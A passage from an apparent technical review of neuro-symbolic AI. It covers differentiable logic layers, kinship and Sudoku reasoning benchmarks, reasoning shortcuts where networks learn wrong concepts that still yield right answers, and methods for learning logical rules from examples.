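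A simpler task provides better evidence of length generalisation. With the help of a language model, the layer determined whether one person was another's ancestor from up to 1,000 sentences such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker". It was trained on at most 16 sentences but got every test question right at every size. The language model alone scored 44% at 1,000 sentences, no better than guessing between yes and no. Because a trained layer amounts to a finite table, a program can check it completely. These checks proved that all 23 layers that had learned the task would answer correctly at any size, provided the facts they received were right and nobody was their own ancestor.

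Real stories are harder to read. The next table gives results on all 1,048 CLUTRR test stories. Mohsenvand left Qwen 2.5, an open language model with seven billion parameters, unchanged throughout, and took the GPT-5 score from earlier work on the same stories.

| System | Stories answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 alone, reasoning step by step | 33.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 plus the layer, with yes-or-no facts | 34.6% |
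| Qwen 2.5 plus the layer, with probabilities | 56.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 plus the layer, with probabilities and a trained reading | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 73.2% |
| The layer with the correct facts | 99.1% |

Exact reasoning was almost useless with yes-or-no facts. Qwen identified 88.6% of the stated relations correctly, but it also named a relation for 31% of the pairs that the story didn't relate, and the layer treated those false facts as true. Using Qwen's probabilities instead added about 22 points, because the layer could choose the derivation with the most probable facts. This is good evidence against settling on one reading before reasoning begins. On ten-relation stories the layer got 51% right, compared with the roughly 30% expected if it had needed ten independent facts, each with an 88.6% chance of being right.

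The last eight points came from training through the reasoner, which is the benefit that advocates of differentiable logic promise. Mohsenvand added a small adjustable map between Qwen's internal state and the list of relations, then trained it on the stories' answers while keeping the rules fixed. The answers improved even though the trained map identified fewer of the stated relations correctly than before, at most 79.1%.

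GPT-5 did better without any added layer. Mohsenvand also cites a score of 67.7% for GPT-4o with expert-written rules and a conventional solver. So on text, the layer mainly brings a small model's score close to those of much larger models.

Errors in CLUTRR's answer key explain little of the remaining gap. Given the correct facts, the layer missed only nine stories, all short ones in which the benchmark's rules lead to two different relations. Some passages may still misstate a relation, but this test couldn't detect that because the layer never saw the text.

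The layer also has limits that training can't remove. It passes on comparisons between counts but not the counts themselves, so it can't do tasks that require a running total. It can't solve parity problems either, though ordinary algebra solves them easily. In one such problem, each equation requires an odd number of three yes-or-no variables to be "yes". Any values for two of them are possible, because the third can always make the number odd. A set of these equations can therefore be contradictory even though every pair of variables looks consistent, and Mohsenvand proves that this kind of layer, which checks variables in pairs, can't tell such a set from one that has a solution.

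Whether this layer counts as logic or a neural network depends partly on definitions. Gradient descent sets the weights, and nobody writes the rules. But the layer checks whether some third person passes both tests, as a logic program does when it applies the rule "a parent of a parent is a grandparent". The layer is integrative in the sense used here because errors in the answer can change what it has learned, although its gradient is a substitute for the true one.

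The system's success shows that exact composition over long chains is possible without a programmer supplying the rules. It is not evidence that general language models learn exact composition, because the system's design already assumes that two relations with a person in common combine into a third.

### Applying fuzzy rules one step at a time

Logic Tensor Networks, which give statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1, normally work toward satisfying all their rules at once, so they are poorly suited to problems where one deduction has to come before another. In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) built a version that works step by step and tested it on images of number puzzles such as Sudoku.

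The system keeps a table of the probability of each digit in each cell. At every step, it calculates how well the table satisfies the rules and adjusts the probabilities to satisfy them better. It pushes each cell towards a definite digit before the next step, and a small network determines when to stop. The comparison system was an ordinary Logic Tensor Network that produced the whole solution in a single step.

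| Test | Step-by-step version | One-step version |
|---|---|---|
| Hard puzzles, after training on easier ones | 36% | 4% |
| Puzzles with new arithmetic rules | 52% | 22% |
| Clues that use digits not seen in training | 62% | 8% |
| Overall, as reported | 51.2% | 11.3% |

The step-by-step version did clearly better on longer deductions, but it also received a training signal after every step, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the steps from that of the extra signal. The result for new digits is odd because neither system could name them. Shahid and Rothe argue that the network could still tell the digits apart, which is enough to apply a rule such as "no digit appears twice in a row".

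A conventional constraint solver would be a much stronger baseline than another Logic Tensor Network. Given the rules and the correct clues, it solves ordinary Sudoku puzzles exactly, however many deductions they need, and it can apply a new arithmetic rule without training. The difficulty would be reading the clues. Both of Shahid and Rothe's systems recognised about 95% of the digits they had trained on, and at that rate all the clues in a 30-clue puzzle would be read correctly only 21% of the time. At 99.5%, roughly the rate that Scallop's sums imply for handwritten digits, this rises to 86%. Improving the digit reader and giving its output to a solver therefore looks like a better plan than teaching a network to deduce.

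One of Shahid and Rothe's own results supports this. A version of the system that they trained on the correct symbols instead of images scored 0.40 on their measure of step-by-step reasoning, compared with 0.85 for the full system. They suggest that learning from imperfect images made the full system's reasoning more robust. Whatever the reason, a reasoner that applied its rules exactly would not do worse when given the correct symbols.

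### Questions that no single chain can answer

In CLUTRR, a single chain of relations between two entities is always enough to answer the question, but many real questions require combining several chains or using a fact that lies on no chain between the two entities.

Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, tested the first kind with relations between regions in space. If region A touches region B at the edge, and B partly overlaps C, then A could be separate from C, touch it, partly overlap it or lie inside it. A second chain linking A to C gives another list of possibilities, and only a relation on both lists can be right. The models received a complete table of the rules, and the facts came as simple codes rather than stories they could misread.

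OpenAI's o3-mini correctly answered 90% of questions with a single chain of nine steps. Its accuracy fell to 48% with two such chains and 30% with three, where random guessing would give 12.5%. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, but the drop is too large to be chance. The model evidently struggled mainly with keeping track of several sets of possibilities and combining them, rather than with following nine steps in a row.

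Khalid and colleagues warn that newer models may soon make these results obsolete, and much better models have appeared since. They also point out that EpiGNN, a specialised neuro-symbolic network designed to combine the results of several chains, solved the same kind of problem almost perfectly, even though it had to learn the rules from examples.

EpiGNN did badly on NoRA, a benchmark designed around the second kind of question and introduced in *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025). Suppose that John is Mary's child, lives in Rome, and goes to school with Eve. Under the rules, people with schoolmates are under age, and children under age live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome too. This conclusion depends on the fact about Eve, but Eve is on no path between Mary and Rome.

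The training problems had up to two of these off-path facts. On test problems with three or more, no network scored above 11%, and EpiGNN scored below 5%. The edge transformer, which keeps a record for every pair of items much as Mohsenvand's layer does, performed best overall. In the main experiment, it solved about 90% of problems like those in training but at most 6% of those with more off-path facts. Building a particular form of reasoning into a network can make it very reliable on problems of that form, but seems to help little with others.

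Language models had trouble too. Das and colleagues gave o3 the complete set of rules, which the other systems had to learn. It was nearly perfect on problems with no off-path facts but solved none of the problems that combined three off-path facts with seven inference steps. It did slightly better on some deeper problems, apparently because they allowed shortcuts.

Das and colleagues used the solver Clingo to compute the correct answers for the whole NoRA benchmark, so a solver given the right facts and rules can answer every question. Differentiable logic has no comparable result on NoRA. Das and colleagues considered Conditional Theorem Provers, a differentiable logic method that was among the first to score almost perfectly on CLUTRR. They left it out because it was too slow for the number of rules in NoRA and could not express constraints, such as the rule that nobody can live in two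 places at once.

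## Whether training through the logic teaches the right concepts

When developers have only final answers to train on, the perception network has to learn what each concept means from the system's errors on those answers. This works only if wrong concepts lead to wrong answers, and often they don't. The network can then learn a reasoning shortcut, in which wrong concepts still produce right answers and training has no error to correct. The false family relations behind some of Scallop's correct answers look like an example.

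### Counting the wrong readings

In a small example adapted from Marconato and colleagues, a system learns to recognise digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sum. The training data contains two kinds of pair: a 4 with a 5, labelled 9, and a 3 with a 2, labelled 5. The network classifies each image separately and treats all images of the same digit alike, so it assigns one value to each of the four digits.

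Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, from 0 and 9 to 9 and 0, and any of them fits the first kind of example. Six pairs add up to 5, and any of them fits the second. That makes 10 × 6 = 60 assignments that give the right sum on every training example, and 59 of them misread digits. One of the 59 reads every 4 as a 9, every 5 as a 0, every 3 as a 1 and every 2 as a 4. A system that had learned this assignment would add a 4 and a 3 and get 10 instead of 7.

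If the training data also includes a third kind of example, two images of a 2 with the label 4, the network must read a 2 as 2 and therefore a 3 as 3, but ten assignments still fit for the 4 and the 5. Adding a fourth kind, a 5 and a 3 with the label 8, leaves only the correct assignment.

The same thing can happen with the rule that a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, if the training data records only whether the car should stop. A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian always gets the right action, and so does one that labels both as red lights. Three situations require a stop: a pedestrian alone, a red light alone, or both. A network that processes the whole scene can classify each one as any of the three without changing the action, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, 26 of them wrong.

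The confusion becomes dangerous when a new rule treats the two concepts differently. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving the trained network into an autonomous ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency. If the network labels a pedestrian as a red light, the reasoner applies its rule correctly to the wrong concept, and the ambulance drives on. Work from 2023 showed that systems trained on BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images, can predict the right action while confusing pedestrians with red lights.

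A system that has learned the wrong concepts can be just as accurate as one that has learned the right ones, and its answers obey the rules just as strictly. The problem may therefore not matter to a developer who will never change the rules or the type of input. But the wrong concepts cause problems wherever they are used later, including in explanations.

### Why more data and other frameworks don't help

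Marconato and colleagues trace the number of shortcuts to the rules, the coverage of the training data, the loss (the quantity that training is meant to minimise) and the family of networks that training can produce.

Some rules reveal more about the concepts than others. Suppose A and B are two yes-or-no concepts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the answer is 2A + B, the four combinations give four different answers, so the correct answer determines both values. If the answer is "A or B", three of the four combinations give the same answer, so training can't tell them apart.

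Greater coverage reduced the 60 assignments to ten and then to one, but only because the network reads each image separately, so whatever it learns about a 2 in one pair applies in every other pair. A network that takes in both images at once could read "2 and 2" correctly and still read "3 and 2" as "5 and 0". For that network, the third kind of example rules out no assignments and adds a new pair with five possible readings, which raises the count from 60 to 300.

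The loss can also distinguish between assignments that fit the answers equally well. For example, it can penalize the system for failing to redraw each image from the concept it reported. If the system reads both 3s and 5s as 4, that concept doesn't determine which digit to draw, so the penalty discourages assignments that merge different digits. It would not eliminate the 36 of the 60 assignments that give all four digits different readings.

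More data of the same kind does not remove any of these causes. A million more images of 4s and 5s with the label 9 would still fit ten readings. In the driving example, even data covering every possible scene would not help, because all 27 assignments give the right action in every scene, so the right assignment has the same loss as the wrong ones.

Changing the logic framework doesn't remove the problem either. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning treat uncertain concepts differently, but once the concepts are certain, all three derive the same answer from the same rules. So a definite but wrong assignment that gives correct answers in one also gives them in the others. The choice of framework can still affect which assignment training finds, and some frameworks may allow mixtures, such as "half pedestrian, half red light", that others penalise.

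### When correct answers guarantee correct concepts

Concepts are identifiable if a system can get every answer right only by giving them their intended meanings. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2025 theorem by Bortolotti and others that reduces identifiability to the counting above. If no definite wrong assignment fits, any system that predicts the training answers perfectly must have learned the right concepts for the training data.

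The theorem applies only if the input shows the concepts unambiguously, each combination of concepts leads to one answer, and the system has the correct rules. Also, when the reasoner splits weight between two readings that lead to different answers, it must give each answer a lower score than it would with all the weight on the reading that leads to that answer. Probabilistic reasoners such as DeepProbLog meet this last condition, while fuzzy ones meet it only with certain formulas for "and" and "or".

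This result assumes unlimited data and perfect training. A 2023 result by Kaifu Wang, Efthymia Tsamoura and Dan Roth covers finite data, for cases where one network reads each of several items separately. It requires that inputs whose items are all the same, such as two 0s or two 1s, each give a different answer. Adding two digits meets this condition, because the doubles give 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18. The question "Are these two bits different?" does not, because two 0s and two 1s both give "no". A network trained on that question could swap 0 and 1 without ever getting an answer wrong.

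The guarantee gets weaker as the number of items grows. Suppose a network misreads a fraction *p* of its images in some consistent way. It misreads both images of a double about *p*² of the time, and those are the cases that must give a wrong answer. A low error rate on answers can therefore hide a higher one on concepts:

concept error ≤ constant × (answer error)^(1/*k*)

where *k* is the number of items. With an answer error of 1%, the second factor is 10% for two items and about 40% for five.

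Ordinary MNIST-addition, which includes all digit pairs, meets the condition, so DeepProbLog's good results on it don't come from a reasoning shortcut. But this also makes one of the field's most popular tests unusually easy in this respect.

Even when only the right assignment fits, training may learn some concepts much better than others. Suppose the label is the larger of two random digits. It is 9 in 19 of the 100 possible pairs but 0 in only one. A label of 0 proves that both images show a 0, but this label is so rare that the network may learn 0 worse than 9.

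### Early failures and later measurements

SATNet, a 2019 system, has a differentiable layer that learns the rules of a puzzle from solved examples. It reportedly solved about 63% of Sudoku boards whose given digits were shown as images. Chang and colleagues showed in 2020 that the training answers had included those digits, so SATNet had in effect received a label for every image. When they removed these labels, it solved no boards. SATNet's task was harder than that of a system whose rules are written by a programmer, because it also had to learn the rules, but Chang and colleagues traced the failure to its inability to connect images with symbols.

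Accuracy on answers can't reveal this kind of failure, so researchers now also check the concepts. The test collection rsbench, which Bortolotti and others released in 2024, provides the correct concepts for its tasks. It also includes a program that can estimate, before anyone trains a system, how many shortcuts a task allows. Where no correct concepts are available, developers can train several networks and compare the concepts they predict. If two networks answer equally well but disagree about the concepts, at least one has them wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are right, since both networks may have found the same shortcut.

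DeepProbLog learns concepts very badly on some rsbench tasks. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) measured its concepts with the F1 score, which penalises missed concepts and false alarms and reaches 100% when there are neither. DeepProbLog scored 4% on MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit-sum task with a restricted set of training pairs, and 25% on Kand-Logic, a task with pictures of coloured shapes that follow a logical pattern. The same system learns digits well from ordinary MNIST-addition, so the low scores probably arise because the training examples in these tasks don't fully determine the concepts.

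### Labels for a few concepts, or more questions about the same ones

The most direct remedy is to give the network labels for some of the concepts. The table shows how many of the 60 assignments would still fit after various additions, again assuming that the network treats all images of the same digit alike.

| Addition to the original two kinds of example | Assignments that still fit |
|---|---|
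| None | 60 |
| Different digits must get different readings | 36 |
| The system must also say whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| One image of a 4, labelled as a 4 | 6 |
| The system must also give the product | 4 |
| One image of a 4 and one image of a 2, both labelled | 1 |

Labelling two images helps more here than adding any number of sums of the same two kinds. In the worst case, though, a network needs far more concept labels. If it looks at a whole scene, it might learn the labelled combinations of concepts and still misread the others, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations. Marconato and colleagues report that concept labels eliminated shortcuts in tests with digits and generated shapes but not in the BDD-OIA driving task.

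Training on several tasks at once means that the same concepts have to explain more answers. Marconato and colleagues use the sum and the product of two digits as an example and say that only the intended assignment remains, but four do. Multiplication, like addition, ignores order, so a network could swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, and still get every sum and product right. Also asking which digit is larger would leave only the intended assignment. Because an extra task can remove most of the ambiguity without removing all of it, the remaining assignments should be counted. Each additional task also needs its own answers, and for many real problems it isn't obvious what the second task should be.

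Developers can sometimes edit the rules instead. A rule that red and green lights never appear together would help separate red lights from pedestrians, provided the training data includes pedestrians at green lights. Developers can't do this for addition, because changing the rule would change what addition means.

Other remedies need no labels. One trains the system to redraw the image from its concepts. Another trains it to assign the same concept to slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images. Both methods discourage the system from merging concepts, but neither can detect when it has consistently swapped two of them. Redrawing is also impractical for street scenes, where a pedestrian is a small part of a complicated picture.

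### One example of each concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia use a handful of labelled images to build a prototype for each concept. The network turns every image into a list of numbers, which acts as its position, and a concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples. A new image gets the highest probability for the concept with the nearest prototype. If "4" and "9" are the only options and the squared distances to their prototypes are 1 and 3, the probability of "4" is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or about 88%. Training adjusts these positions so that labelled images land near their prototypes and the predictions for unlabelled images satisfy the rules.

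With one labelled example per concept, Andolfi and Giunchiglia raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic. They also prove that prototypes reduce the number of shortcuts, but the proof assumes that images of the same concept already cluster around one prototype. That seems reasonable for digits, but less so for a concept like "pedestrian", which can look very different from one image to the next. They report better concepts on BDD-OIA too, although Marconato and colleagues list both prototypes and full concept labels as failing to prevent every shortcut on that dataset.

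*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, September 2026) combines prototypes with a search over possible concept combinations. A solver or other program first generates a store of combinations that obey the rules. For each training example, the system picks several combinations that fit the label, scores them by how well the images match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the best-scoring ones. The rules determine which combinations are eligible, but no gradient passes through the rules.

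The table compares this search with a similar search that uses no labelled images, and with a method that uses prototypes with the semantic loss as a differentiable penalty. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Task and method | Concepts correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, search without labelled images | 27% | 5% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes with semantic loss | 85% | 74% |
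| MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes with search | 96% | 93% |
| Small Sudoku, search without labelled images | 32% | 76% |
| Small Sudoku, prototypes with semantic loss | 99% | 91% |
| Small Sudoku, prototypes with search | 99% | 90% |
| Kand-Logic, prototypes with semantic loss | 91% | 84% |
| Kand-Logic, prototypes with search | 90% | 82% |

In the Sudoku task, the system judges whether a four-by-four board of handwritten digits is valid. Without labelled images, it judged 76% of boards correctly but read only 32% of digits correctly. Much of this gap arises because a valid board stays valid if all its 1s and 3s are swapped. There are 24 ways to rename four digits, and a board's validity is the same under all of them. Some of the misread digits may therefore be consistent renamings, which a developer could correct afterwards with a few labelled images, unless the network reads two different digits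 as the same one.

In MNIST-EvenOdd, the digits in each training pair are both even or both odd, while each test pair has one even and one odd digit. The wrong concepts learned in training produce wrong answers on these new combinations, so answer accuracy falls to 5%. A developer who tested only on combinations seen in training could easily miss the problem.

These results weaken the case for differentiable logic a little further. Prototypes with an ordinary search did about as well as prototypes with a differentiable penalty on two tasks and better on the third, and they trained faster on all three. Both methods need labelled images, which seem to matter more than the gradient. However, the search also needs someone to generate a representative store of valid combinations, which could be hard for problems with many irregular rules.

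### Checking the rules before training

Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, April 2026) describes a method that gives the rules and known answers to a conventional solver, which searches for every assignment that fits them. If the solver finds only the intended assignment, no shortcut of the kind it searched for exists.

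In one of their examples, a network must match four kinds of image to the digits 0 to 3, using each digit once. The digits for the first and fourth images must sum to 3, and so must those for the second and third. Eight assignments meet these conditions. Fixing the first image to its correct digit leaves two, and fixing the second as well leaves one. The repair algorithm fixes concepts one at a time in this way until no alternative remains.

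Checking only whether two concepts could trade places can miss wrong assignments that still fit the rules. Suppose three symbols follow one another in a cycle, and the rules specify only which comes next. Swapping any two breaks the order, but shifting all three by one or two places preserves it, so two wrong assignments still fit. Searching every possible assignment catches these cases.

Each repair amounts to a concept label, because someone has to know the correct value to fix it. The search helps a developer find out which labels are needed and when to stop. Takemura and colleagues prove that confirming the absence of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so probably no method can do it quickly for every large problem. Choosing the smallest set of repairs is also hard in general. The method seems best suited to tasks with few concepts and explicit rules, where a developer could run it before paying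 anyone to label images.

### Changing how the logic trains the network

If all frameworks share the same definite shortcuts, a new framework can help only by steering training towards the right concepts. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (July 2026), Takemura and Inoue tried to do this by writing the rules as a table of numbers. Each cell stands for one statement, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3". When a rule fails, the gradient goes directly to the statements responsible.

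The main test uses only the digits 0 to 4. It starts with the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These determine 0 and 1, but three different readings of 2, 3 and 4 fit the sums. Adding 0 + 2 leaves only the correct reading, and the fullest version also adds 0 + 3 and 0 + 4. The next table shows the percentage of digits each system read correctly. NeurASP is an earlier system that pairs a network with a conventional logic solver.

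| System | Four sums | Five sums | Seven sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP, with rules that list the digit pairs | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, with an ordinary rule for addition | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The 41% scores fit the theory well. The digits 0 and 1 make up about 41% of the test images, so a system that classified them perfectly and used a shortcut for the rest would score close to 41%. With five sums the shortcuts are gone, yet NeurASP with an ordinary addition rule still scored 41%, so an unambiguous task evidently doesn't ensure that training finds the right concepts.

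The comparison is less convincing as evidence for the new method. The rules used specify the intended digits, so the rule for a sum of 5 accepts only the reading "2 and 3". This is close to labelling the images, and NeurASP's results with five sums suggest that it helps a great deal. A reasoning shortcut can't explain DeepProbLog's 0.2%, because only one assignment fits the rules. DeepProbLog's training must have failed in some other way, perhaps because of how the experiment was set up.

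A second test covered a different way to satisfy a rule without learning from it. The system gets no labels for the digit 6, only a rule that if an image turned upside down looks like a 9, the original is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. A network trained with the semantic loss did this and recognised none of the 6s. Takemura and Inoue's method recognised 92%, but an older system, DeepStochLog, recognised 98%. On a second collection of handwriting, Takemura and Inoue's method scored 42% and DeepStochLog scored 57%.

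The new method can evidently help a network learn from a rule it could otherwise satisfy trivially. But Takemura and Inoue tested it only on handwritten digits, and the method has no way to distinguish pedestrians from red lights if the rules always treat them alike.

### Systems that report doubt about their concepts

If a developer can't remove a shortcut, the system should at least report uncertainty about the affected concepts. In the driving example, it should have high confidence in its decision about whether to stop but divide probability between a pedestrian and a red light. Most neuro-symbolic systems instead assign high confidence to a single interpretation.

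One cause is that many systems simplify the computation by treating the concepts as independent given the input. Suppose either of two concepts is enough for "stop", and the network can't distinguish which one is present, so it gives each a probability of 50%. Under independence, the probability that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5, so the probability of "stop" is only 75%. Training pushes this toward 100%, which the network can reach only by becoming certain about at least one of the concepts. It therefore has to settle on one reading even though the data gives no reason to prefer it.

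The question "Are these two bits different?" shows the same effect. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the first and second bits are 1, the probability of "yes" is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

A network that represented its uncertainty accurately would give equal weight to "1 and 0" and "0 and 1". With independent concepts, it can do this only by setting *p* and *q* to 0.5, which also gives a quarter of the probability each to "0 and 0" and "1 and 1". The answer "yes" then gets 50%, and it reaches 100% only if the network gives all the probability to one of the two readings.

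A 2024 method called BEARS gets around this by training several networks and rewarding them for finding different concepts that give the same correct answers. One may read pedestrians as red lights while another does the opposite. Averaging their predictions gives about 50% for each of these concepts, but the networks agree about green lights, so confidence stays high there. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten networks are enough in practice, though training them still takes several times as much compute as training one.

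Neurosymbolic diffusion models need only one network. They begin with every concept hidden and reveal them in steps, so a later concept can depend on an earlier one. For example, the network can make the first bit 1 or 0 with equal probability, then set the second to the opposite value with certainty. It still treats concepts revealed in the same step as independent, so it can reuse existing techniques for fast logical inference. Marconato and colleagues report that these models match or beat BEARS at representing uncertainty and at identifying concepts in unfamiliar conditions.

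Neither method determines which reading is right, but the uncertainty shows where labels would be most useful. A developer could ask people to label pedestrians and red lights but not green lights. In experiments with BEARS, choosing labels this way worked better than relying on an ordinary system's confidence, which is often uninformative.

### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained vision-language model has seen countless pictures with captions that mention pedestrians or traffic lights, so it is unlikely to swap the two. Marconato and colleagues suggest that pretraining has much the same effect as concept labels and training on several tasks. Developers who use the model as it is don't train it on final answers, so it can't learn a shortcut from such training. The model may still misread things, and Marconato and colleagues cite evidence that such models sometimes miss even basic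 visual concepts.

The risk returns when developers train the model through the logic. Mohsenvand's experiment on family stories may be an example, because training on answers raised the number of correct answers while the system identified fewer of the stated relations correctly. Pretraining should still reduce the risk, because training tends to strengthen whichever interpretation the network already prefers among those that fit the answers. A model that starts by reading a 4 as a 4 will probably keep doing so, but it could still learn wrong assignments because they fit the answers equally well.

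It probably helps least with concepts that were rare in the model's original training, which are also the ones where training through the logic could help most. A developer who needs such concepts would benefit from counting the shortcuts first and having an expert label at least one example of each concept. Collecting more final answers of the same kind might not make the network any better at recognizing the concepts.

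## Where the rules come from

Most of the successes described so far began with rules that people wrote. People gave DeepProbLog the definition of addition, wrote the rules of the game into Scallop's maze program, and supplied the programs that Stein and colleagues compared. If people always have to write the rules, neuro-symbolic systems can only work in domains that someone has already formalised. Learning rules from examples, known as rule induction, would remove that limit. But a learned rule can fit every training example and still be wrong, so a system that learns its rules also needs evidence that they are correct.

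### Giving every candidate rule a weight

Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette introduced the best-known differentiable method, ∂ILP, in 2018. ILP stands for inductive logic programming, an older field in which programs learn logical rules by searching for them, and ∂ is the symbol for a derivative. A system normally either includes a rule or leaves it out, so training has no gradient to follow. ∂ILP therefore uses all the candidate rules at once, each to a different degree.

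Suppose the system is given two facts, that Ann is Bob's parent and that Bob is Cal's parent, and has to learn what "grandparent" means. It also gets two labeled examples: Ann is Cal's grandparent, and Ann is not Bob's grandparent. The method first lists every rule that fits a template. Three candidates are enough for this example, and each starts with a third of the total weight.

| X is Y's grandparent if... | What the rule derives | Weight at the start | Weight after one training step |
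|---|---|---|---|
| X is a parent of Y's parent | Ann–Cal | 33% | 63% |
| X is Y's parent | Ann–Bob, Bob–Cal | 33% | 14% |
| Y is X's parent | Bob–Ann, Cal–Bob | 33% | 23% |

The system then applies all three rules to the facts, and each conclusion gets the weight of the rule that derived it. "Ann is Cal's grandparent" and "Ann is Bob's grandparent" therefore both start with a value of 0.33. The first should be 1 and the second 0, so the gradient raises the weight of the first rule and lowers the weight of the second. The third rule also loses weight, although neither label contradicts it, because the weights must add up to 100% and it doesn't derive the true example. Training repeats this until one rule has nearly all the weight, and a person can then read that rule.

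Some conclusions, such as who is whose ancestor, need several rounds of this soft forward chaining, in which the system feeds its conclusions back in as facts. Defining "ancestor" also takes two rules, one for parents and one for more distant ancestors. Evans and Grefenstette therefore gave weights to pairs of rules.

The number of candidate rules grows quickly with the number of relations and the length of the rules. With 20 family relations, there are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible rules of the form "r1 then r2 gives r3", such as "brother then daughter gives niece". Fewer than 100 of them are enough for CLUTRR. A single relation such as "niece" has 400 candidate rules, which form about 80,000 pairs of rules. Chaining three relations instead of two raises the total to 160,000. With 100 relations, there are a million candidates even for rules that chain only two.

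The training data doesn't adequately test most of those candidate rules. If no training story contains a brother's daughter, the labels don't favor "niece" over "aunt" as the conclusion, and the 20 rules that begin "brother then daughter" keep their initial weights.

Neural theorem provers, which Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel introduced in 2017, give each symbol a vector and let two symbols match to the degree that their vectors are close. An ordinary prover can apply a rule about "parent" only to facts that use exactly that symbol. If "mum" matches "parent" at 0.9 and "dad" matches it at 0.8, a neural theorem prover can apply the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent to a mum's dad, and the proof gets the score of its weakest match, 0.8. To learn a new rule, the prover starts with a template whose relations are blank vectors, and training moves each vector towards those of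 relations that make the proofs succeed. A person can then read the rule by finding the named relation nearest to each vector.

Letting a prover match words with similar vectors saves people from writing a separate rule for every synonym. But words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors even when they differ in ways that matter to the logic. "Brother" and "sister" would probably have similar vectors, and a prover that substitutes one for the other will sometimes conclude that a nephew is a niece.

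### Learning kinship from stories

*Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes DSR-LM, a system that combines rule learning with reading. The small language model RoBERTa extracts family relations from a story, and Scallop derives the answer using weighted rules. Training uses errors in the answer to adjust both RoBERTa and the rule weights.

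Zhang and colleagues used a language model to set the starting weights of the 8,000 candidate rules. They prompted it to complete sentences such as "Mary's brother's daughter is her ...", then gave the rules it proposed a weight of 0.5 and all others at most 0.1. Without these starting weights, they explain, a senseless rule could keep a high random weight because no story used it. To keep the computation manageable, the system works with a sample of 150 rules at a time.

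They trained on 10,000 stories of two or three hops and tested on stories of two to ten.

| System | CLUTRR accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, prompted to reason step by step | 25.6% |
| GPT-3, trained further on the task | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa alone | 34.5% |
| Best network without rules | 39.9% |
| DSR-LM | 61.0% |
| DSR-LM with 92 handwritten rules | 61.3% |

The baselines are much weaker than current models, so the last two rows are now the most useful. Learned rules did practically as well as handwritten ones, which suggests that most of the remaining errors came from reading the stories. When the researchers gave the reasoner the correct facts and started its rules from random weights, it scored 98.8% on stories of four to ten hops. Differentiable rule induction therefore works very well for a small closed domain with clean facts.

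DSR-LM didn't learn quite the same rules that the researchers had written. Of the 92 rules with the highest weights, 70 matched the handwritten list. Some of the top-ranked rules are fine, such as "a sister's mother is one's mother". But the top ten also include "a daughter's aunt is one's sister" and "a son's uncle is one's brother". A daughter's aunt may just as well be the other parent's sister, which makes her a sister-in-law. The rule is only reliable in a world of simplified families, and DSR-LM could not have learned that from the training stories.

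Zhang and colleagues also wrote constraints by hand, such as "if A is B's father, then B is A's son or daughter", and accuracy fell to 51.5% without them. So although the system didn't need the handwritten rules for combining relations, it still needed someone who understood how the relations fit together.

Learning the rules along with the concepts also creates more reasoning shortcuts. A system that learns the addition table can label a 3 as "7" and a 7 as "3". If it also swaps the matching rows and columns of the table, every sum will still be right, even if the training data includes every pair of digits. Any of the 3,628,800 ways of renaming ten digits works equally well. DSR-LM is less prone to this because its language model could already roughly interpret "brother", and because the answers use the same words as the concepts.

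### Rules that never settle on one relation

In most of these systems, a person could eventually read the rules. *SoftReason* (AbdAlmageed, 2026) gives up some of that readability to make the whole path from image to answer differentiable. The system answers questions about photographs of named people, using relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each question, it uses 20 people, places or other things and 100 relations, and stores a value between 0 and 1 for each of the 40,000 possible facts.

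SoftReason has eight channels where another system would have a list of rules. Each channel joins two facts through a shared middle term, as a rule does, but each of its two places holds a mixture of all 100 relations. With invented numbers, the first place might be 60% "born in" and 40% "lives in", and the second 70% "is a city in" and 30% "is the capital of". The channel then acts as four rules at once:

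| Rule | Share of the channel |
|---|---|
| born in, then is a city in | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% |
| lives in, then is a city in | 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% |
| born in, then is the capital of | 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% |
| lives in, then is the capital of | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% |

A channel reduces to an ordinary rule only if each mixture narrows to a single relation. Otherwise, it can blend up to 10,000 pairs of relations. The channel's conclusion is also a mixture and depends on the question, so the same channel can support "nationality" for one question and "place of work" for another.

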